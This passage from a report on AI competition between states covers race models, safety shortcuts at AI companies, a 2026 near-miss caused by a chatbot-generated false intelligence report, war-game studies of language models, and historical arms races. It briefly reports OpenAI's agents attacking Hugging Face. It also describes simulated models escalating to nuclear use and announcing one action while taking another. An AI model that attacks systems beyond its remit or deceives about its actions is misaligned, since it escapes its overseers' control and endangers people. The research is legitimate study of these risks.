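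A longer version of the RAND model brings in speed. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and until it arrives the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. A country earns C per round if both keep to the baseline and F if it accelerates alone. If each country chooses one pace and sticks to it, both keep to the baseline as long as:

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

When c is 1, the second bracket is 0.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the baseline has to yield about 0.02 a year more than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 0.2 more, nine times as much. So when racing is tempting, fast progress makes restraint harder even if neither country has a lead. If both governments thought c was 2, the effect would reverse, because faster progress would bring the shared danger closer as well as the prize. Accelerating may instead yield more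 than the baseline before AGI arrives, in which case countries that think c is 1 would race at either speed.

Countries that can react to each other's choices have another reason for restraint, since each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best when AGI is distant, because a country that cheats then faces many rounds of retaliation. It also requires each country to notice when the other has sped up.

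Root is less optimistic about repeated contests. In Root's sabotage game, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but competition gets worse when the game is repeated or when AGI breakthroughs also bring "wonder weapons". Abraham and colleagues' model suggests a possible reason: the threat of later punishment is a weak deterrent if one breakthrough could end the contest.

### Companies cutting corners

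Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that unrestrained competition encourages companies to cut corners on safety and security. There is some evidence of this at the leading American developers. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI launched the model a day before a Google conference, so the pressure probably came more from Google than from China. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with months for GPT-4.

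Shorter tests do not prove that the models were less safe, because testers may now work faster and know better what to look for. Changes to companies' own rules are stronger evidence. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to let it relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise to train a model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

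Both companies made their own precautions depend on what their rivals did, which is roughly what the race models predict. It is harder to connect haste to actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that a leading developer can lose control of its systems during its own work, but not that a slower schedule would have prevented the attack.

### Less time to learn and less time to decide

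Armed forces also take time to discover what can go wrong with new equipment. Stafford and colleagues cite a warning by the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes a new military capability possible. They also point to the Second World War, when American forces moved rapidly from biplanes to jets and aviation accidents within the United States killed more than 15,000 people. Some of those deaths reflect the huge number of people learning to fly, but unfamiliar aircraft probably contributed.

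Suppose an air force needs two years to learn the faults of a new AI system. If it replaces the system every ten years, it spends a fifth of its time using one it does not fully understand. If rapid progress leads it to replace the system every two years, it never fully understands the one it is using. This would be true for either the leader or the laggard, as long as its air force kept buying the latest equipment.

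In a crisis, leaders may have only minutes to decide. They can save time by handing decisions to subordinates or machines, but that creates other risks. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, knowing this made it more likely that someone down the chain of command would do something foolish. In 2019 the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider an automated system for nuclear retaliation, because new weapons were leaving a president too little time to respond.

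Extra time is valuable mainly because it lets people check a warning. Suppose that during a crisis there is a one in 1,000 chance of a real attack on any given day. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one in 100 days without an attack. When it sounds the alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9%. If officers have time to consult a separate system with the same accuracy, and both report an attack, the chance rises to about 91%.

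The second system helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two AI programs trained on similar data, or given the same faulty report, could easily make the same mistake. Their agreement would then make officers more confident without giving them much new information.

AI could also give leaders more time. If it analysed satellite images in one minute instead of an hour, people could spend the other 59 minutes checking its conclusion. But a government that fears its rival will act sooner may skip that check and act 59 minutes earlier, in which case AI would speed up the decision without improving it.

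The risk of accidents also depends on how far people trust machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task of identifying aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a person. People with very little experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with slightly more tended to trust it too much. The most knowledgeable were better balanced. Most participants were members of the public, so trained officers might behave differently, but the results suggest that an armed force could trust AI too much for a time when it first adopts it widely.

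### The report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation published on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes a near miss in spring 2026. During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the American armed forces, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

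Four sources told CNN about a US plan to intercept a Chinese ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with an AI chatbot.

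The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence from a special operations headquarters in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. This step added no independent check, but it gave the mistake the same format as verified intelligence, which probably made other officers less likely to question it.

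One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that CNN did not say where the ship was going. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

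Boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port with China's agreement and found none. China was angry for years, but nobody fired a shot. The case also shows that American intelligence could make this sort of mistake without a chatbot. The 2026 incident was more dangerous because armed troops were about to board a ship in the middle of a war, with little time for diplomacy.

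Several details suggest that haste played a part. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* notes that the Pentagon had issued an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" in January to spread AI faster. Officials saw AI partly as a way to avoid falling behind China. But different parts of the government used different tools and had no common standard for verifying the output. Some officials said AI added to the pressure on analysts to work faster, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny.

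So a policy meant to keep up with China may have helped bring American forces close to a confrontation with a Chinese ship. The United States had the more advanced AI at the time, but its lead did not prevent the mistake, which human checkers caught just before the operation began. One source told CNN that the intelligence agencies had seen other AI errors of this type, but there are no public figures on how many of these errors officers catch early, late or never.

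### Language models in simulated crises

To study how AI would behave in a crisis, researchers have had language models play national leaders. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne ran 21 simulated crises between nuclear-armed states using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could announce one action while taking another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in, even when it was losing badly.

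Payne found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more willing to escalate when given a deadline. A state that expects to fall permanently behind in a technology race also faces something like a deadline. But the experiment was small, with 21 games among three models, and the models knew they could not really kill anyone. Newer models, which might behave differently, have since replaced all three.

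Earlier work found similar problems. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual safety training, and no government could sensibly let it make military decisions.

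These results are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their decisions changed more with the details of the scenario. The simulated team members also seldom argued with each other, so their discussions lacked one of the main benefits of talking a decision through.

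In all three experiments the models made the decisions, while governments are more likely to use AI for advice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested advice more directly in 2025 by giving seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, recommended escalation much less often than others. A government could therefore get more cautious advice by choosing a different model, perhaps without realizing it.

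None of this shows that AI advice restrains human leaders. To test that, researchers would have to run a simulated crisis, give AI advice to only some of the leaders, and compare their decisions. Even cautious advice could affect countries differently. The models in the 2025 study often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain in the same situation. If both sides in a crisis followed such advice, Washington would act more aggressively than Beijing, and Beijing could not know that a quirk of the software was part of the reason.

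## Past technology rivalries, from battleships to missiles

Past rivalries give some evidence of what leaders do when their own cities are at stake, because historians can now read much of what those leaders wrote at the time. Simulated crises cannot show this. The useful questions about each rivalry are how fast the technology moved, who was ahead, what each side could see of the other's progress, and whether they fought.

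### Battleships before the First World War

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. According to Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones. That ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he hoped it would push Britain to treat Germany as an equal. In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships finished or under construction, and Germany had 24.

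Britain then made its own fleet obsolete with HMS *Dreadnought*, which it built in about a year and commissioned in December 1906. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, while existing battleships usually had four. Steam turbines also made it about three knots faster (Brose, 2014, *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*). Britain's long lead in older ships suddenly counted for much less. By the end of 1909, Britain had commissioned seven of the new large ships, and a year later Germany had five.

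The gap soon widened again, because Britain could build faster and pay more. By Bönker's count, Britain had built or was building 45 of the new ships when war came in 1914, and Germany 26. Brose counts only 37 British ships, which would mean Germany had reached Tirpitz's ratio, but Britain was well ahead on either count. In 1913 Britain spent about twice as much on its navy as Germany. Germany also had to pay for a huge army, and borrowed to pay for half of its new battleships. Its shipbuilding budget fell by 15% after 1911.

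Britain and Germany misjudged each other even though battleships are among the easiest weapons to count. In 1909 British leaders suspected Germany of secretly speeding up construction, and after a public panic Britain ordered eight large ships in a single year. German leaders feared a surprise British attack on their fleet. Ship counts also didn't show differences in quality. In Brose's view, the German navy was better at gunnery by 1914, partly because its range finders worked faster.

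In talks with Britain about slowing the naval race, Germany offered to build warships more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain wanted the slowdown first and refused to promise neutrality, because staying neutral might let Germany defeat France and Russia. The talks ended in 1912 without a deal.

Historians disagree about how much of the Anglo-German naval buildup was a race. Many who study the Royal Navy now play down the German threat and point out that British planners worried more about France and Russia until after 1906. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) replies that it was a race, in which each side built more and larger battleships because it feared the other. The two accounts could each be accurate for different years.

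Historians also disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. Bönker says that Britain had won the race early and that it did not cause the decision to fight in 1914, although it made Britain and Germany much more hostile to each other. Brose thinks the race helped bring Britain into the war, because if Germany had beaten France and destroyed the French fleet, Britain might have faced a stronger naval rival alone. On Brose's account, Britain went to war partly because it feared losing its clear naval lead.

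Germany's admirals do not seem to have been content with second place after failing to catch up. In October 1913 Tirpitz worried that the whole fleet policy had been in vain, and his biographer Patrick Kelly describes him as fatalistic about a possible war. But when the Kaiser and his commanders discussed war in December 1912, Tirpitz had asked for a delay because the navy was not ready. The pressure to fight soon came mainly from the army, which was worried about Russia.

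### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

Germany had the strongest army in Europe in 1914 but expected to lose that lead. Russia's "Great Program" of June 1914 would raise its peacetime army from 1.3 million to almost 1.9 million by 1917, while Germany had 811,000 men. The programme would also give Russia 8,358 rapid-firing field guns, compared with Germany's 6,004 in 1914. New railways, built partly with French loans, would bring Russian troops to the German border much sooner. This threatened the German war plan, which relied on defeating France before Russia was ready.

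New weapons contributed less to this shift than numbers and railways did. Armies were adopting machine guns and better artillery quickly, but leads tended to be short. In 1904 only France had field guns that absorbed most of their own recoil, which let them fire much faster. By 1908 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Britain had them too. So 1914 is good evidence about rapid shifts in power, but only indirect evidence about rapid technological change.

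German leaders could see most of what was coming. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted to enlarge the German army further, but by May 1914 it was clear that parliament would not pay for this. Early in June he said, "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us." At the end of that month a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne. During the crisis that followed, Moltke said that Germany would never again find such a favourable situation. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a way", because military leaders had told him Germany could avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

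In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland draws on cases like this to argue that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. Germany fits the theory well. It had the best army, but Russia had far more people and land, so Germany could expect to fall further behind as Russia industrialised. This is the kind of shift that can lead to war in Powell's model.

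Other historians give the fear of Russia less weight. In 1961 Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted the war to become a world power, which would make ambition at least as important as fear. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility across several governments that took risks without understanding where those risks would lead. Bethmann Hollweg's admission also calls for some caution, because he had helped start a disastrous war and had good reason to say that he acted from fear.

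The timing is also a problem for the theory. Russia was close to helpless in 1905, after losing a war against Japan and facing a revolution at home. Germany used the opportunity to bully France over Morocco but did not attack. At the meeting in December 1912, Moltke called for war "the sooner the better", but no war followed. Fear of decline probably made German leaders much more willing to fight, but they also needed a crisis that gave them an ally and an excuse.

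Other countries shared Germany's thinking. According to Brose, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908 and Italy invaded Libya in 1911 partly to act before Turkey grew stronger. In 1913 the Italian and Austrian naval staffs planned a Mediterranean campaign that they expected to win in 1914 or 1915 but not later, when new French battleships would be in service. Preventive reasoning seems to have been common before 1914, and states acted on it most readily against weak opponents.

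### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. By Copeland's logic, it had a strong reason to attack because it was bound to lose an enormous advantage. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the military historian Gentile finds that the idea of a preventive attack on the Soviet Union became widespread among American planners after 1945. The planners were often cryptic about it because many Americans strongly believed that their country should never strike first.

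The bomb was also less decisive than it seemed. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. According to the historian Holloway, an official committee reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A preventive war would therefore have been long and very destructive, and it might not have stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

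American intelligence also thought there was plenty of time. In July 1949 it estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. The test took place in August 1949. A government that planned to attack shortly before its rival got the bomb would have missed its chance without knowing it.

The loss of the American nuclear monopoly led to more talk of preventive war. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows that American officials between 1949 and 1954 often expected to lose their remaining nuclear advantage soon, and that many took preventive war seriously. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy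 the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

Presidents did not approve preventive war. NSC-68, a major policy review in April 1950, rejected it because it would be repugnant to many Americans and would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. The review recommended a large military build-up instead. Eisenhower was still part of this debate in 1953, when he wrote to Dulles about the unbearable cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever, but by the end of 1954 his official policy had also ruled out preventive war.

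Trachtenberg's evidence supports part of Copeland's account. The United States, as the declining leader, did consider attacking, and changes in the balance affected how much risk officials were willing to run in Korea and elsewhere. But the United States could respond to the Soviet bomb without attacking, by building many more bombs of its own. Its stockpile grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 1,000 by 1953. Germany in 1914 no longer had the political support for a similar buildup.

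The monopoly did not stop the weaker side from starting a crisis, either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to West Berlin, more than a year before it had a bomb. Stalin apparently judged that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a blockade, and he was right. American and British aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

### Sputnik, the missile gap and Cuba

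In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket of the same type. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in the most important military technology of the time. That year American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

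The missile gap actually favoured the United States. The first Soviet ICBM was large, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, so the Soviet Union deployed very few of them. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hid this by boasting about mass production. American spy planes had photographed only parts of the country, and the flights over it ended after a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. That August, satellite photographs began to settle how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. By September 1961 the American estimate had dropped to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably lower.

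In October 1961 the United States announced what it had learned. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The speech reassured Americans and their allies, but it also showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed.

The following spring Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba. The plan included 40 launchers for shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union already had large numbers of these missiles, and from Cuba they could reach much of the United States. Deploying them there would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to hit American territory. Historians still argue about whether Khrushchev mainly wanted to improve the nuclear balance or to protect Cuba from an American invasion. Khrushchev gives both reasons in his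 memoirs, and the plan could have served both.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the clearest example of a trailing state taking a dangerous risk to catch up. The leading state's fear of decline then made the crisis worse. Copeland stresses that Kennedy and his advisers felt they had to act before the Soviet missiles in Cuba became operational, in only days or weeks. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after 13 days in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

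The missile gap also complicates the case for openness. Secrecy led the United States to build more missiles than it needed to match the Soviet force. When satellites revealed that the gap did not exist, the United States became less afraid, but the Soviet Union became more desperate. Better information did prevent one kind of mistake, since an American president who still believed in the gap might have feared a Soviet first strike during the crisis.

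The Cuban missile crisis seems to have made both governments more careful. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* notes that Khrushchev's government warned Chinese communists in 1963 that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle". But the Soviet Union kept building missiles, and by 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States, which had stopped at 1,054. Although a trailing state had caught up within a decade, the United States did not attack. Powell's model would not predict an attack, because by then a war would have destroyed both countries.

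### Plans to attack China's nuclear programme

The American government came closer to planning a preventive attack on China, a much weaker rival. Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan, and expected even a few bombs to raise China's standing. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show how seriously Kennedy took China's programme. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s.

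In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, sent the Pentagon a list of ways to put pressure on China. The list included propaganda, sabotage, a naval blockade, air strikes on nuclear sites and a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering letter, the Chiefs called open military force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union cooperated, because China might retaliate and the war might spread. In July Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether Khrushchev would help or at least stand aside. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

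The administration kept looking for other options. In September Kennedy met Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, who proposed dropping commandos near the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far into China without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had drawn up a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

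State Department official Robert Johnson made the most careful case against attacking. In an October 1963 study, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. Because American forces could hit China but China could not hit the United States, he reasoned, Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon unless China was attacked first. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports his view that even Chinese ICBMs would not remove this "basic asymmetry". The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, adds that Johnson saw the bomb's direct military value to China as a deterrent against attack.

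Johnson's second study, in April 1964, examined a possible attack. American intelligence might not know about every site. A successful strike would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. In the earlier calculation of when an attack is worthwhile, Johnson's first study lowered the estimated loss from letting the rival succeed (L), while the second lowered the estimated chance of preventing that loss (s) and raised the estimated direct cost (c).

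On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack it unprovoked. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The title of The Diplomat's article overstates the influence of Robert Johnson's study, because Burr and Richelson mention several other reasons for holding back, including the Soviet refusal to help, the president's election campaign as the candidate of peace, and the wish to keep China out of the Vietnam War.

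The intelligence was even worse than Robert Johnson feared. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first bombs of the other nuclear powers had. They wrongly thought a plant at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor, and made it a main target for possible sabotage. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they considered unfinished. In August 1964 they expected no test before the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before the test, CIA scientists predicted one within six to eight months.

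If American or Taiwanese forces had destroyed only Baotou, they would have started a conflict with China and left its main source of bomb material intact. Unlike Iraq in 2003, China did have a weapons programme, but in both cases the United States knew much less than its leaders needed to know before attacking.

China's later behaviour mostly supported Robert Johnson's view. It promised on the day of the test never to use nuclear weapons first, and the bomb did not lead it to attack American allies. In 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union, like the United States, did not attack them.

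### The war scare of 1983

Twenty years later, Soviet leaders were the ones who feared falling behind. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany, and these could reach Moscow in five to six minutes, according to The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure*. President Ronald Reagan had also announced a programme to develop missile defences. Soviet specialists fed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors into a computer model of the rivalry. It calculated that Soviet power would fall to 45% of American power by 1984, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015).

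From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It was the last part of a larger series of exercises simulating a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The National Security Archive (2013) identified at least four features that earlier exercises had lacked. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

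A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the exercise might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Jones and colleagues, who obtained the review after 12 years, consider it the strongest evidence that the danger was real. The reviewers had access to American intelligence files and conducted more than 75 interviews. They described more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, helicopters moving nuclear weapons from storage to combat units, and a halt to almost all other Soviet military flights from 4 to 10 November. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise his own forces' readiness. The reviewers praised that decision but attributed it to instinct, because nobody had warned him how worried Soviet leaders might be.

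In *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), the historian Simon Miles examines the same week from the Soviet side, using documents from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and other members of the Soviet alliance, the Warsaw Pact. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real intentions. Their spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Soviet leadership's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulating the use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide.

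Miles traces most accounts of the scare to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky remembered seeing urgent telegrams about a possible attack, but nobody has found them in an archive. Many Soviet officers and officials said afterwards that they had not feared an attack that week, and some had never heard of the exercise.

Miles has the better evidence about what Soviet leaders believed, although the most important Russian archives remain closed and former officials may not want to admit to panic. The American review has useful evidence about what Soviet forces did. The two accounts are partly compatible, because commanders could have raised the readiness of some units as a precaution while the leaders in Moscow expected no attack. Even a precaution would have been dangerous if Perroots had responded with an alert of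 his own.

Soviet leaders did have a deeper fear about the balance of power. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader the following year, told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one. Andropov thought it was seeking superiority to force the Soviet Union to give in without a fight. In Fearon's model, a declining state has the same worry about the terms it will have to accept later. But Andropov did not see nuclear war as a solution. He told Harriman in June 1983 that war by miscalculation was a common enemy of the two countries.

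### False alarms

The most direct danger that autumn may have come from a Soviet satellite warning system that was only about a year old. On 26 September 1983 it reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, and the general staff in Moscow accepted his judgement. Miles takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders were not expecting an attack. A more frightened general staff might have believed the alarm.

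The United States had similar failures while it was ahead in computing. On 9 November 1979, screens at its air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused displays to show up to 2,200 incoming missiles. Neither fault resulted from the balance of power, so a clear lead would not have prevented either.

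False alarms are more dangerous during a crisis, when people more readily believe they are under attack. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

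In each of these incidents, people had a few minutes to check the alarm against other information or common sense. Faster weapons shorten that time for both sides. Petrov's case also supports Geist and Lohn's warning about newly introduced capabilities, because the designers had not yet learned that sunlight reflecting off clouds could cause false alarms from the satellites.

### How the United States overtook Britain

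The rise of the United States is the best-known case of one great power overtaking another without a war between them. The American economy became larger than Britain's in the 1870s. *Dreadnought* (Ross, 2004) reports that the naval handbook *Jane's Fighting Ships* ranked the American navy second in the world in 1906, behind Britain's, and put Germany's fifth.

Britain treated its two challengers, the United States and Germany, differently. It accepted arbitration when the United States intervened in a border dispute over Venezuela in 1895, and in 1901 it agreed to let the Americans build and control a canal across Central America. In 1906 it accepted an American claim to police foreign investments in Latin America, although Britain was the largest investor there. Brose notes that the Royal Navy then began moving ships from the Caribbean to home waters, where they could face Germany.

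So the size of a rival's fleet did not determine how threatened Britain felt. Power transition theory stresses Americans' contentment with the existing order, but distance probably mattered too, since American battleships were an ocean away and German ones were across the North Sea. Britain would also have struggled to defend Canada, and it needed its forces for rivals closer to home. A common language and extensive trade may have helped, although the two countries also had both in 1812, when they went to war.

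The transition was also easy to see and slow enough to give Britain decades to adjust. Britain could give up its position in the Americas piece by piece without endangering its survival. If AI shifted power between the United States and China within a few years, both would have less time to adjust.

### Comparing the cases

| Rivalry | Speed of change | Who was ahead | What the rivals could see | Result |
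|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany at sea, 1898–1914 | New type of battleship in a year, new fleets in under a decade | Britain | Ships, but not plans or gunnery | No war over the race, but they fought in 1914 |
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | Russian army to grow by 45% in three years | Germany, expecting to decline | Most of the build-up | War |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Four years from the first American bomb to the first Soviet one | United States | Very little of the Soviet programme | Berlin crisis, no war |
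| United States and Soviet Union, 1957–62 | Five years from the first ICBM to the Cuban crisis | United States, though many believed otherwise | Little until satellites arrived | Cuban crisis, no war |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Almost ten years from Mao's decision to a test | United States | Most of the main sites, which analysts misread | Attack considered and rejected |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1983 | New missiles with a few minutes' warning | United States | The exercise, but not what leaders believed | Alert, no war |
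| Britain and the United States, around 1900 | Several decades | Britain, then the United States | Almost everything | Peace |

Trailing states caused the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and Germany started the naval race from behind. The states that considered preventive war were ahead and expected to lose ground. Germany acted on the idea in 1914, at least in part, while the United States rejected preventive war against both the Soviet Union and China. Both trailing and leading states therefore created danger, as the argument about rivalry "whoever leads" predicts, but in different forms.

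Rapid changes in military technology usually passed without war. The *Dreadnought*, the atomic bomb and the ICBM each transformed military power within a few years, and none led directly to a war between great powers. The one war in the table that followed closely from fear of a power shift had more to do with soldiers and railways than with a new technology. That shift was also the only one in which the declining state had a plan for winning a war quickly, no nuclear weapons to fear and little political support for arming further.

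Seven cases are too few to measure the effect of speed. Three involve the same two countries, and the first two rivalries ended in the same war. The five rivalries that stayed peaceful may still have been dangerous. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of war, there would still have been about a 33% chance that all five would avoid it.

Most of these cases are famous because something alarming happened, so they probably make technology rivalries look more dangerous than they usually are. Graham Allison's larger count of power transitions also depends on which cases he includes. And most of the evidence of restraint comes from the nuclear age, when leaders had another reason to avoid war that had little to do with who was ahead.

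Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians emphasise uncertainty and context, which makes them reluctant to draw the general lessons that policymakers want. The choices of Soviet leaders in 1962 and American leaders in 1964 depended on the particular people involved and what they knew at the time. A different president might have bombed Cuba before Khrushchev could withdraw the missiles, and the table would then list the same technology as the cause of a war.

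## What statistical studies say about arms races, the balance of power and war

Political scientists have examined dozens or hundreds of disputes to see which ones became wars. Their studies suggest that rivals who armed quickly were more likely to fight, at least before 1945. It is much harder to tell from these studies whether the arming caused the fighting, and they provide very little evidence about the speed of technological change.

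### Arms races and disputes that became wars

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was rising before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' rates together and counted a high product as an arms race. Twenty-three of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

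In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) tried to replicate this with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and got a very different result.

| | Wallace: became wars | Wallace: did not | Diehl: became wars | Diehl: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 23 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| No arms race | 3 | 68 | 9 | 64 |

In Wallace's data, 82% of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 4% of other disputes. In Diehl's data, the figures are 23% and 12%. If arms races made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as Diehl's about 30% of the time.

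Diehl changed two things, one of which was the index. Wallace had multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so a build-up by only one of them could look like a race. If one country's military spending rises by 30% a year and its rival's by 3%, the product is 90, about the same as when both rise by 9.5%. Diehl counted only build-ups in which both sides were arming quickly.

The other change concerned the world wars, which Wallace split into pairs of opposing countries and counted pair by pair. A war between three allies and three opponents contains nine such pairs, so a single decision to fight can appear in the data as nine wars. Much of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, and arms races preceded both.

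Diehl's result is only weak evidence that arms races are harmless, because it rests on 13 disputes that followed an arms race. The true share of such disputes that become wars could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 50%.

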